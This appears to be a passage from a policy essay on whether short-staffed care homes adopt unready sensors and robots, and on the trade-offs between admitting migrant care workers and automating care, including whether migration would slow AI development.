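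The middle group matters most for deployment pressure. Someone who prefers an aide to a robot may still prefer a robot to waiting 40 minutes for the toilet. If everyone in that group had this preference, acceptance of the same robot would be 13% in a home where an aide always comes quickly and 84% in a home where nobody does. High acceptance in a short-staffed home might then be due more to the waiting time than to the robot.

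Larger surveys cover people's characteristics more than their circumstances. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* describes a study of 4,890 people in Japan, including older adults, families, care staff and robot developers. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness for home-care use*, developers worried mainly about safety and privacy, and people under 65 were the most willing to use home-care robots. That age group is also the least likely to need one soon.

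A related survey of 525 people in Japan, 163 in Ireland and 170 in Finland found that, in all three countries, people who followed news about robots or had a good impression of them were more willing to use them. *Empowering older adults with home-care robots*, from SeAMK, a Finnish university of applied sciences, reports that convenience also mattered in Japan. To learn how much a shortage affects consent, researchers would have to describe the same device to everyone and vary only the wait for a human aide or the number of staff on duty.

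*Perceptions of Humanoid Robots in Caregiving* (2024) asked 269 administrators of American nursing homes whether humanoid robots would be useful to them. It reports that 88.7% called them useful or very useful and 21.3% less useful or not useful, which adds up to 110%. One figure is probably wrong by ten points, so the favorable share was either 88.7% or 78.7%, a large majority either way. Humanoid robots were hardly used in care at the time, so the administrators were judging an idea. Their enthusiasm shows demand that sellers could meet before anyone had good evidence that the robots worked.

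Japan's rule for homes with fewer staff requires them to explain the sensors to residents or their families, get their agreement, and let residents have a sensor switched off. But a home that has already cut its night staff because of the sensors has to find someone to check on a resident who refuses one. Families who know this may find it hard to say no.

### Who would notice a failure

Oversight becomes harder as staff become scarcer, because the home lacks the people who would catch a sensor's mistakes. An aide who still does her rounds finds the resident whose fall the sensor missed, and the home learns that the system failed. If the rounds have stopped, she may find the resident at breakfast without knowing whether the fall happened five minutes or five hours earlier. The home with the least supervision can therefore record the fewest sensor failures.

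In a 2022 Japanese survey of 1,153 residential and overnight care facilities, 28.4% had a committee responsible for the safe and effective use of care robots. Facilities with a committee more often said that the devices had helped residents and staff, though better-managed homes may be more likely to set one up. The government has since made a committee on safety, quality and workload compulsory for these services, with a transition period from 2024 to 2027. During that period, a home can still use sensors without a committee to review what goes wrong.

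General product rules cover only part of the risk. ISO 13482, an international safety standard first published in 2014, covers dangers such as collisions and loss of stability in robots that move around a home, assist a person's body or carry someone. It doesn't cover an alarm pad under a mattress, although whether anyone comes to help may depend on that pad. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration places bed-exit alarms in its lowest risk class, and manufacturers generally don't need its clearance before selling one. This makes sense when the alarm supports a nurse on the ward, but the classification stays the same when the alarm replaces the nurse, which is much riskier.

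Whether a device is ready therefore depends on both how well the manufacturer built it and how a home staffs its wards. Japan's notice comes closest to reflecting this, since it requires homes to test devices and staffing together. It also requires daily fault checks, regular inspections with the manufacturer, and training based on near misses. But each home's own committee investigates the near misses. Local authorities review the four test results and a summary of the committee's discussions, and can ask for more documents.

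A single home also has too few serious accidents to learn from. Suppose, with invented figures, that a home has a fall every second night, or about 45 during a three-month trial, and that 2% of falls break a hip. The home would expect about one broken hip. If thinner staffing doubled the risk, it would expect about two, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. If nine homes combined their records, they would expect about eight broken hips, or 16 if the risk had doubled, which should be a large enough difference to notice. Falls that the sensor misses are more frequent than broken hips, so one home could measure them in three months, provided somebody compared every fall with the sensor's log.

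### Which homes adopt first

A good argument against the idea of deployment pressure is that struggling homes don't buy technology. Installing sensors in every room takes money, training and someone with time to reorganize the work. Consistent with this, Eggleston and colleagues found that homes with robots were more likely to have a human resources manager. If the homes that adopt technology are mostly well run, they have decent fallback care and little reason to use unready systems.

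The latest Japanese data support this for the more demanding systems. Homes can claim a higher monthly fee if they have sensors in every room, intercoms and record software, and can show that care has held steady while staff work fewer hours. In October 2025, 8.45% of specified facilities claimed it, but only 1.36% of the small community-based ones, or five homes. For the lower fee, which requires only one kind of device and a committee, the shares were 30.64% and 21.25%. The ministry acknowledged that small providers also have trouble recruiting when it asked for money to help them. The homes that most need to save labor are therefore probably well behind in adopting these systems.

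The first users also care for people with lighter needs. On Japan's scale of care needs from 1 to 5, residents of specified facilities average 2.70, compared with 3.92 in special nursing homes. People with lighter needs are more likely to get up by themselves and fall, which makes sensors useful, but they need less help with washing, eating and turning in bed. A staffing ratio that works for them may not work for people with heavier needs.

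However, Eggleston and colleagues suspected that homes with hiring problems were more likely to buy robots. The cheapest devices also don't need good management or much money. Far more Japanese facilities use mat-type bed sensors than claim either fee. A manager with an unfilled night post can buy a few mats without changing anything else, and no trial covers this kind of purchase.

Well-funded, well-managed homes therefore seem to adopt the elaborate systems first, under the closest supervision. Deployment pressure is more likely to appear in cheap devices and posts that managers quietly leave unfilled, and in places with the least fallback care, such as remote areas and the homes of people who live alone. Regulators have no staffing ratio to enforce for a person living alone. If a local government in Korea gives her a talking doll and later cuts her weekly visit because she has it, she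 moves from the second row of the table to the third.

Nobody has measured how often a shortage of carers brings unready systems into use, in private homes or in institutions. Researchers would need to know when a provider installed a system, how many posts or visits the provider had before and afterwards, and how many people needing help were found late. Japan already collects staffing ratios every year, and could match them with accident records and the dates when care homes bought their sensors. The comparison would also need care homes that lost workers but bought no sensors, because only they show how residents would have been cared for without the sensors.

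## Is it better to admit workers or to build machines?

One argument for admitting more care workers is that a fully staffed care home has little reason to rush an untested sensor into use. But the public debate over migrants and machines is mainly about how limits on migration affect technological progress. Some people believe the limits usefully encourage invention, while others believe they lead inventors to build machines that would make no sense if more workers were admitted.

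### The case for people

In his 2023 essay "People Over Robots," the development economist Lant Pritchett favors admitting workers. His example is long-haul trucking. American drivers earned a median of $23 an hour and drivers in developing countries around $4, so there was no worldwide shortage of people who wanted the American job. American firms couldn't hire them, so they put money and talent into replacing drivers instead. Pritchett argues that borders distort the price of labor, which leads firms to invent ways to save labor even though it is abundant worldwide.

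Over a year of 2,000 hours, the difference in pay comes to $38,000 per driver, before adjusting for higher prices in the United States. A self-driving truck would have to be very useful to outweigh that loss. The argument for admitting workers is even stronger in elder care. A self-driving truck at least delivers the cargo, but no machine can wash and dress a frail person, so keeping out aides hurts the older person as well as the migrant.

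Voters may not accept Pritchett's accounting, though, since most of that $38,000 goes to a foreigner and governments answer to their own citizens. The abundance of young workers may also not last, because birth rates are falling in most of the countries migrants leave. A good lifting machine would eventually be useful in Indonesia and the Philippines too, and manufacturers anywhere could copy its design.

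### The case for machines

J. D. Vance, the US vice president, said in a 2025 speech that cheap labor was "a crutch that inhibits innovation," whether firms got it by moving factories abroad or by bringing workers in. NumbersUSA, an American group that campaigns for lower immigration, similarly argues that migration delays modernization. The Critic's *We need automation, not mass migration* applies this argument to Britain, which has fewer working robots than Thailand. China has more than 1.5 million, and Japan and South Korea have about 400,000 each. The article adds that migrants' birth rates usually converge on the local average, so a country that relies on migration to maintain its workforce must keep admitting people indefinitely.

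Economists can make a stronger version of Vance's argument. If firms buy too few machines because they can learn for free from the machines other firms buy, cheap labor makes the problem worse. If a country did without cheap labor for a while, its firms might adopt machines that they would all want to keep even if the workers came back.

If cheap foreign labor were the main obstacle to using machines for hands-on care, such machines should have been common in Japan, which subsidized care robots for several years while admitting hardly any foreign care workers. Yet in 2017 few Japanese nursing homes had a bathing aid. The Critic's robot counts come mostly from factories. The article is enthusiastic about automation, but it accepts that governments still have to think carefully about how to fill gaps in social care, the work that aging countries most need people to do.

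In *Immigration, Innovation, and Half-Truths*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2025) responds to Vance's speech. He agrees that restricting migration speeds up labor-saving invention but denies that this makes the restrictions worthwhile. He compares them to a child breaking a window. The owner may replace it with a better one, but had not done so before because the money was more useful elsewhere. Inventors' time is also limited, and if they spend it replacing workers who would gladly have come, they have less left for problems that no number of workers can solve, such as fatal diseases.

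Caplan also mocks an instructor who wanted the government to double the gasoline tax every year so that brilliant people would search for a substitute. The example partly works against him, because the price of gasoline does not include the harm from pollution, which is why many economists favor some tax on it. Vance's argument would work in the same way if the price of migrant labor left out a cost, such as the learning that firms miss when they put off buying machines. But a government could then fund the research directly, as Japan does, without leaving nursing home jobs unfilled.

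The farm evidence supports Caplan, since farmland that depended on Mexican workers lost value after 1964 despite the new harvesters. His trust in market prices is harder to apply to care, where governments set the fees and a post can stay empty for months because nobody accepts the wage. But care doesn't support Vance's argument either, because nursing homes with unfilled posts already have a strong reason to automate, and new migration limits would mostly add to their vacancies.

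### Which workers a country with AI needs

The economist Tyler Cowen suggests that AI shifts the need for migrants toward lower-wage manual workers. If software can draft contracts and write code, a country gains less from admitting another lawyer or programmer, but needs at least as many people to lift, clean and repair things. Kimi Onoda, the Japanese minister, concluded from the same progress in AI that Japan would need fewer foreign workers. Her conclusion follows only if AI replaces manual work about as quickly as office work.

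Cowen's suggestion also has a weakness, because office workers who lose their jobs could do some of the manual work. A government might reasonably want to find out how many would before it recruits abroad. But care jobs would have to pay enough to attract them, and a 55-year-old accountant may not be able to turn patients in bed all day.

### What the Southampton model found

Barker and Bijak (2024), in *Can robots and migration help address the challenges of ageing*, modeled Germany and Poland as two economies linked by migration to estimate how far migration and automation could each relieve European labor shortages. In the model, Germany begins with more than six times as many robots per worker as Poland and pays low-skilled workers about 3.8 times as much in euros.

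Firms in the model use robots and low-skilled workers interchangeably, so their low-skilled input is a simple sum:

(workers × hours × labor productivity) + (robots × robot productivity)

"Low-skilled" here means everyone without a higher education qualification. Barker and Bijak took the firm's choice between filling a low-skilled vacancy and automating it from Leduc and Liu, and set

probability of automating the post = (value of a robot − value of the open post) / cost scale

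In an invented example, a robot is worth €3,000 more to the firm than an open post and the cost scale is €10,000, so the firm automates 30% of such posts. Firms can't automate high-skilled posts. Unemployed Polish workers decide where to look for work by comparing wages and the chance of being hired in both countries, after subtracting the cost of moving.

Barker and Bijak tested what happens when German robots suddenly become more productive. Output rises and firms post many more vacancies, which attracts more low-skilled Poles to Germany. The labor market still tightens, because vacancies grow faster than the number of people available to fill them. Most low-skilled wages fall under the threat of automation, although low-skilled migrants earn more. When the whole German economy becomes more productive, firms use more migrants and more robots and are still short of workers.

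In a third test, Barker and Bijak stopped firms in their model from automating faster in response to that general rise in productivity, and more migrants came. They conclude that automation in the destination country reduces low-skilled migration. In the first test, however, better German robots attracted low-skilled Poles. Robots in the model do some of the jobs migrants would have done, but they also create others by making the economy grow, and either effect can be larger.

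The finding that neither migration nor robots solve the problem of aging is weaker than it sounds. Barker and Bijak kept the age structure of the native population fixed because their model covers only a few years, so the population in it doesn't get older. They also assumed that each improvement keeps only about 70% of its strength from one quarter to the next, and fitting the model to data from 2002 to 2019 barely changed that figure. At that rate, about 24% of an improvement remains after a year (0.7⁴), so the gains are bound to be short-lived.

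The model also fits care work poorly. It has no separate care sector, its robot figures come from industry, and it assumes robots can do everything a low-skilled worker does, which no care device can. It also rules out the automation of high-skilled work, which Cowen expects AI to bring. The 2024 paper contradicts itself on whether migrants are perfect substitutes for German workers. If they are, they compete with Germans for the same jobs, and if they aren't, the two groups may make each other more productive.

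Barker and Bijak later simulated Germany, Sweden, Italy and Poland for a chapter in *A Resilient Future of Europe*, edited by Dearden and Weissenburger (2025). More migration and more automation filled some but not all of the gaps in each country. Raising women's participation in the workforce to the level of men's helped Italy and Poland a great deal, and Germany and Sweden much less. Raising the employment rate of people aged 65 to 74 to that of people aged 55 to 64 helped all four countries.

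That last change would be very large. In the data for the 2024 model, only about 13% of low-skilled German-born people aged 65 to 74 were working or looking for work, compared with 69% of those under 65. Many people in their late sixties could work part-time in an office or a shop and free younger people for other jobs, but few could start a job that requires lifting patients. Some also care for a parent or spouse without pay, and that care would have to come from elsewhere.

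Bijak said in the University of Southampton's *Can robots and migration help address the challenges of ageing* (2025) that neither migration nor automation was a "magic bullet," and that nobody knows exactly how the parts of an economy will react to a change. He and Barker are more definite about care work, which they say robots and AI cannot fully do.

### Migrants and the countries they leave

Migrants usually gain a lot by moving, though less than exchange rates suggest. German wages are more than three times Polish wages in euros, but after adjusting for prices they were 2.16 times as high in 2000 and 1.60 times in 2022. As the gap closes, fewer Poles will have a reason to move, and Germany will have to recruit in poorer countries further away. Automation does not directly benefit these workers, except perhaps by making their jobs lighter if they do get a visa.

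When care workers migrate, their home countries may lose carers they need. Poland's working-age population fell from 27.2 million in 2009 to 24.4 million in 2022, so a Polish aide who moves to Germany eases one aging country's shortage by worsening another's. Ukrainians filled some of the gaps in Poland after 2022, but a growing number have since moved on to Germany for higher pay. Barker and Bijak see a particular risk of brain drain when people leave countries that are themselves aging.

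Countries with many young people and too few jobs lose less when aides emigrate, particularly since aides take far less time to train than nurses. The money migrants send home also helps their families. But a woman who moves abroad to work as an aide can't look after her own mother, and wage statistics don't measure that loss.

Pritchett's argument is therefore strongest for recruitment from young, poor countries and weakest for recruitment within an aging Europe. A rich country could reduce the harm to the countries it recruits from by paying to train more aides than it takes. Machines avoid this harm, but only for the tasks they can do.

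### Care visas and working conditions

The most detailed recent American plan for admitting care workers is *A direct care worker visa policy to support the aging US population* (Watson, 2026), which proposes a temporary visa called the H-1D. Tara Watson, an economist at the Brookings Institution, said in September that the country will need about 1.3 million more direct care workers in ten years than it has today, and that local recruits and normal immigration are unlikely to be enough.

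The H-1D visa would last three years and be renewable, possibly with a path to permanent residence, according to The Hamilton Project's *Who will care for an aging America* (2026). It would be open to direct care workers in the United States and abroad. Those already in the country who switched to the H-1D would not add to the workforce, but they would be less likely to drop out of it when another program ends, as Haitians did.

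Employers would have to pay at least the 75th percentile of local direct care wages, which is at least as much as three-quarters of local care workers earn now. Watson wants this rule to keep employers from using migrants to undercut other workers. It would also answer much of Vance's complaint, because an H-1D aide would not be cheap. In the earlier example, the fully staffed home found a sensor slightly too expensive when aides earned $16 an hour. If the local 75th percentile were $19, the same home would buy the sensor for a ward staffed by H-1D workers.

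Under the wage rule, a home that hires ten H-1D aides full-time at $19 an hour instead of $16 pays about $60,000 more a year, and its other aides will soon ask for the same wage. Unless public fees rise too, the visa might mostly help the homes that have the least trouble recruiting.

Providers and workers' representatives both welcomed the plan. Maggie Elehwany of Argentum, an association of senior living companies, called it "a commonsense solution," though she said no single measure would be enough. Haeyoung Yoon of the National Domestic Workers Alliance, which has long wanted a legal route for immigrants in care jobs, also supported it. Employers benefit from having more workers, so Yoon's support is better evidence that the wage rule would help aides.

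The freedom a visa gives workers matters as much as their pay. The H-1D would depend on having a job, as the H-1B visa for skilled workers does. Britain's care visa also tied workers to a sponsor, and some sponsors exploited them. An article in Generations, the journal of the American Society on Aging, warns that structural flaws in many American guest worker programs routinely lead to exploitation, and favors a path to citizenship instead. Abuse is easier to hide in home care, because there may be nobody else in the house.

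The Migration Policy Institute's *A New Way Forward for Employment-Based Immigration* proposes a "bridge visa" that is not limited to care work. An independent body would set the number of visas each year, starting at 350,000. Workers could change employers and sue over wage violations, and their workplaces would be subject to random audits. Employers could use only federally registered recruiters. Watson could add most of these protections to the H-1D without changing its purpose, but employers who pay to recruit workers from abroad will object if those workers can leave after a month.

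In June 2026 Representative Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico introduced a smaller plan, a bill that would open 100,000 visas to people who look after children or older people (Paras 2026, *In South Valley, Vasquez pitches bill to open 100,000 immigrant visas*). Even if every visa went to elder care, that would be about one-thirteenth of the increase Watson expects to need.

Other estimates of the need are much higher. *Rep. Gabe Vasquez Introduces Careworker Visa Act* (2026), from Vasquez's office, projects 4.6 million unfilled caregiving jobs by 2032, and Generations' *Care for America* counts at least 9.7 million direct care jobs to fill by 2034. The largest figure evidently includes every job that opens when a worker quits, so it partly reflects how badly the sector retains its workers. Better pay and less heavy lifting could reduce it without any new visas.

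### What each choice costs the public

Estimates of the fiscal cost of migrants vary widely because they count different things. Watson (2024), in *How immigration reforms could bolster Social Security and Medicare solvency*, calls immigrants a net gain for both programs. Most arrive young and pay in for decades before drawing benefits. The Critic gives a lifetime cost of £234 billion for 800,000 recent migrants to Britain, or about £290,000 each. But the Centre for Policy Studies, the think tank that produced the figure, later said people should stop using it because the official data behind it had changed.

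Migrant care workers probably pay less in tax over a lifetime than the cost of the public services they and their children use, because their wages are low. The same is true of many citizens in the same jobs. Estimates of this balance also usually leave out the tax that relatives stop paying when they give up a job to replace a missing aide.

The best fiscal argument for machines is that they don't draw pensions or need schools and housing. But Barker and Bijak point out that machines don't pay taxes either. Governments also often pay part of the purchase price. The public saves money only if care homes with machines need fewer paid hours, and the Japanese studies that found more staff in homes with robots don't show such a reduction.

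A government can lower the fiscal cost of migration by making visas temporary, so that workers leave before they retire. But the savings depend on denying workers the security that would protect them from bad employers. A path to residence costs more but treats workers better, and economists can't settle whether the savings or the workers' treatment should count for more.

### What older people want

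Older people seldom get a say in this debate. In the Japanese poll, 84% of people said they would welcome or accept a robot, but they weren't asked whether they would rather have an aide from abroad. Preferences probably also depend on the task. Some people may prefer a machine's help with using the toilet because it is less embarrassing, but still want a person at mealtimes. Others may not want a foreign aide, or may struggle to understand one, which is a serious problem for someone with dementia.

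The Niskanen Center's *Immigrant labor holds the key to whether Americans can age at home* cites Butcher and colleagues' finding that older Americans are more likely to stay at home where immigrant workers are plentiful. If most of them prefer home to an institution, this is indirect evidence that migration gives more people what they want. Sensors and check-in calls may do the same for people who need little physical help, but someone who has to be lifted twice a night needs a person there.

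### Which choice is easier to undo

Nobody knows how good care machines will be in 2040, so it matters how easily a government can correct a mistake. If machines improve and it turns out to have admitted too many workers, care homes can shrink their staff by not replacing people who leave. If 15% of care workers left each year, as in the Japanese homes in the 2017 survey, a home that stopped hiring would have about 44% of its staff left after five years (0.85⁵).

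The opposite mistake, turning workers away for machines that don't arrive, is harder to fix. Residents go without help while the government reopens recruitment, and by then good workers may have gone to other countries. A sensor is easy to remove, but a care home that cut its night shift because of the sensor has to find and train new people.

This favors admitting workers while the machines are unproven, at least for the people who need care. A voter who objects to immigration itself will see it differently, because aides may stay in the country after they leave care work. After West Germany stopped recruiting guest workers in 1973, many of them stayed and brought their families, partly because they might not be let back in if they went home.

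The Generations article *No Immigrants Means No Caregiving System* argues that a temporary visa for elder care could work, because few workers on American farm and hotel visas overstay. But those workers come only for a season, while older people need care all year. A resident with dementia would lose a familiar aide each time a visa ran out.

Governments can also undo migration too quickly. In PBS's *Closing Doors*, health policy researcher David Himmelstein said that if the immigrants working in American nursing homes and home care leave, their jobs will almost certainly stay empty. The Trump administration has paused immigrant visas for 75 countries, and at least one in five immigrant direct care workers comes from one of them, according to KFF.

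Changing the terms for people who have already arrived can have a similar effect. The British care company Lifted surveyed 1,162 care workers on sponsored visas in the winter of 2025–26, and 69% said they would leave or consider leaving if they had to wait 15 years to settle permanently. Lifted has an interest in keeping these workers, and some who would consider leaving might stay. Still, migrants can choose another country, so a government that wants to keep the option of employing them has to offer terms it will stick to.

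### Would more low-wage migrants slow down AI?

Some people who think AI is advancing dangerously fast use Vance's argument that cheap labor discourages automation to support more immigration. They reason that a country could slow AI down by admitting more low-wage workers. Some also suggest admitting fewer highly skilled workers, so that AI companies have fewer researchers.

The Bracero and German patent studies support part of the first idea, because both linked plentiful low-skilled labor to fewer labor-saving inventions. So a large inflow of farm workers, drivers and cleaners could well reduce investment in robots that pick fruit, drive trucks or clean floors.

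It is a much bigger claim that admitting workers would slow AI in general. In San's study, labor scarcity mostly changed which crops inventors worked on and had little effect on the total number of patents. Engineers who lost interest in fruit-picking robots might work on chatbots instead. Unlike a harvester built for one crop, a language model is useful for thousands of tasks, most of them office work that low-wage migrants don't compete for.

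Suppose, with invented figures, that AI developers earn 10% of their income from automating tasks that low-wage migrants could do, and that a very large inflow of migrants cuts demand for that automation by a fifth. Developers would lose 2% of their income. The real loss would probably be smaller, because developers sell worldwide and a country controls only its own visas.

Admitting more migrants could even speed up AI. Caplan wants to welcome nannies, cooks and drivers partly because they would give scientists more time for research. Immigrants also help to build the data centers that train AI models. Nobody has measured these effects against the weaker incentive to automate, so it isn't clear that admitting more migrants would slow AI down.

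Limits on skilled migrants would affect AI companies more directly, and the American quotas of the 1920s suggest that such limits can slow invention. But companies can now move the work to other countries. The economist Britta Glennon found that multinational firms hired more people abroad when the United States restricted skilled visas. A country that limited skilled migration to slow AI might mainly shift AI research to Canada or China.

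Migration limits could have a much quicker effect on where employers use existing AI, because fall sensors and record-keeping software are already for sale, as tomato harvesters were in 1964.
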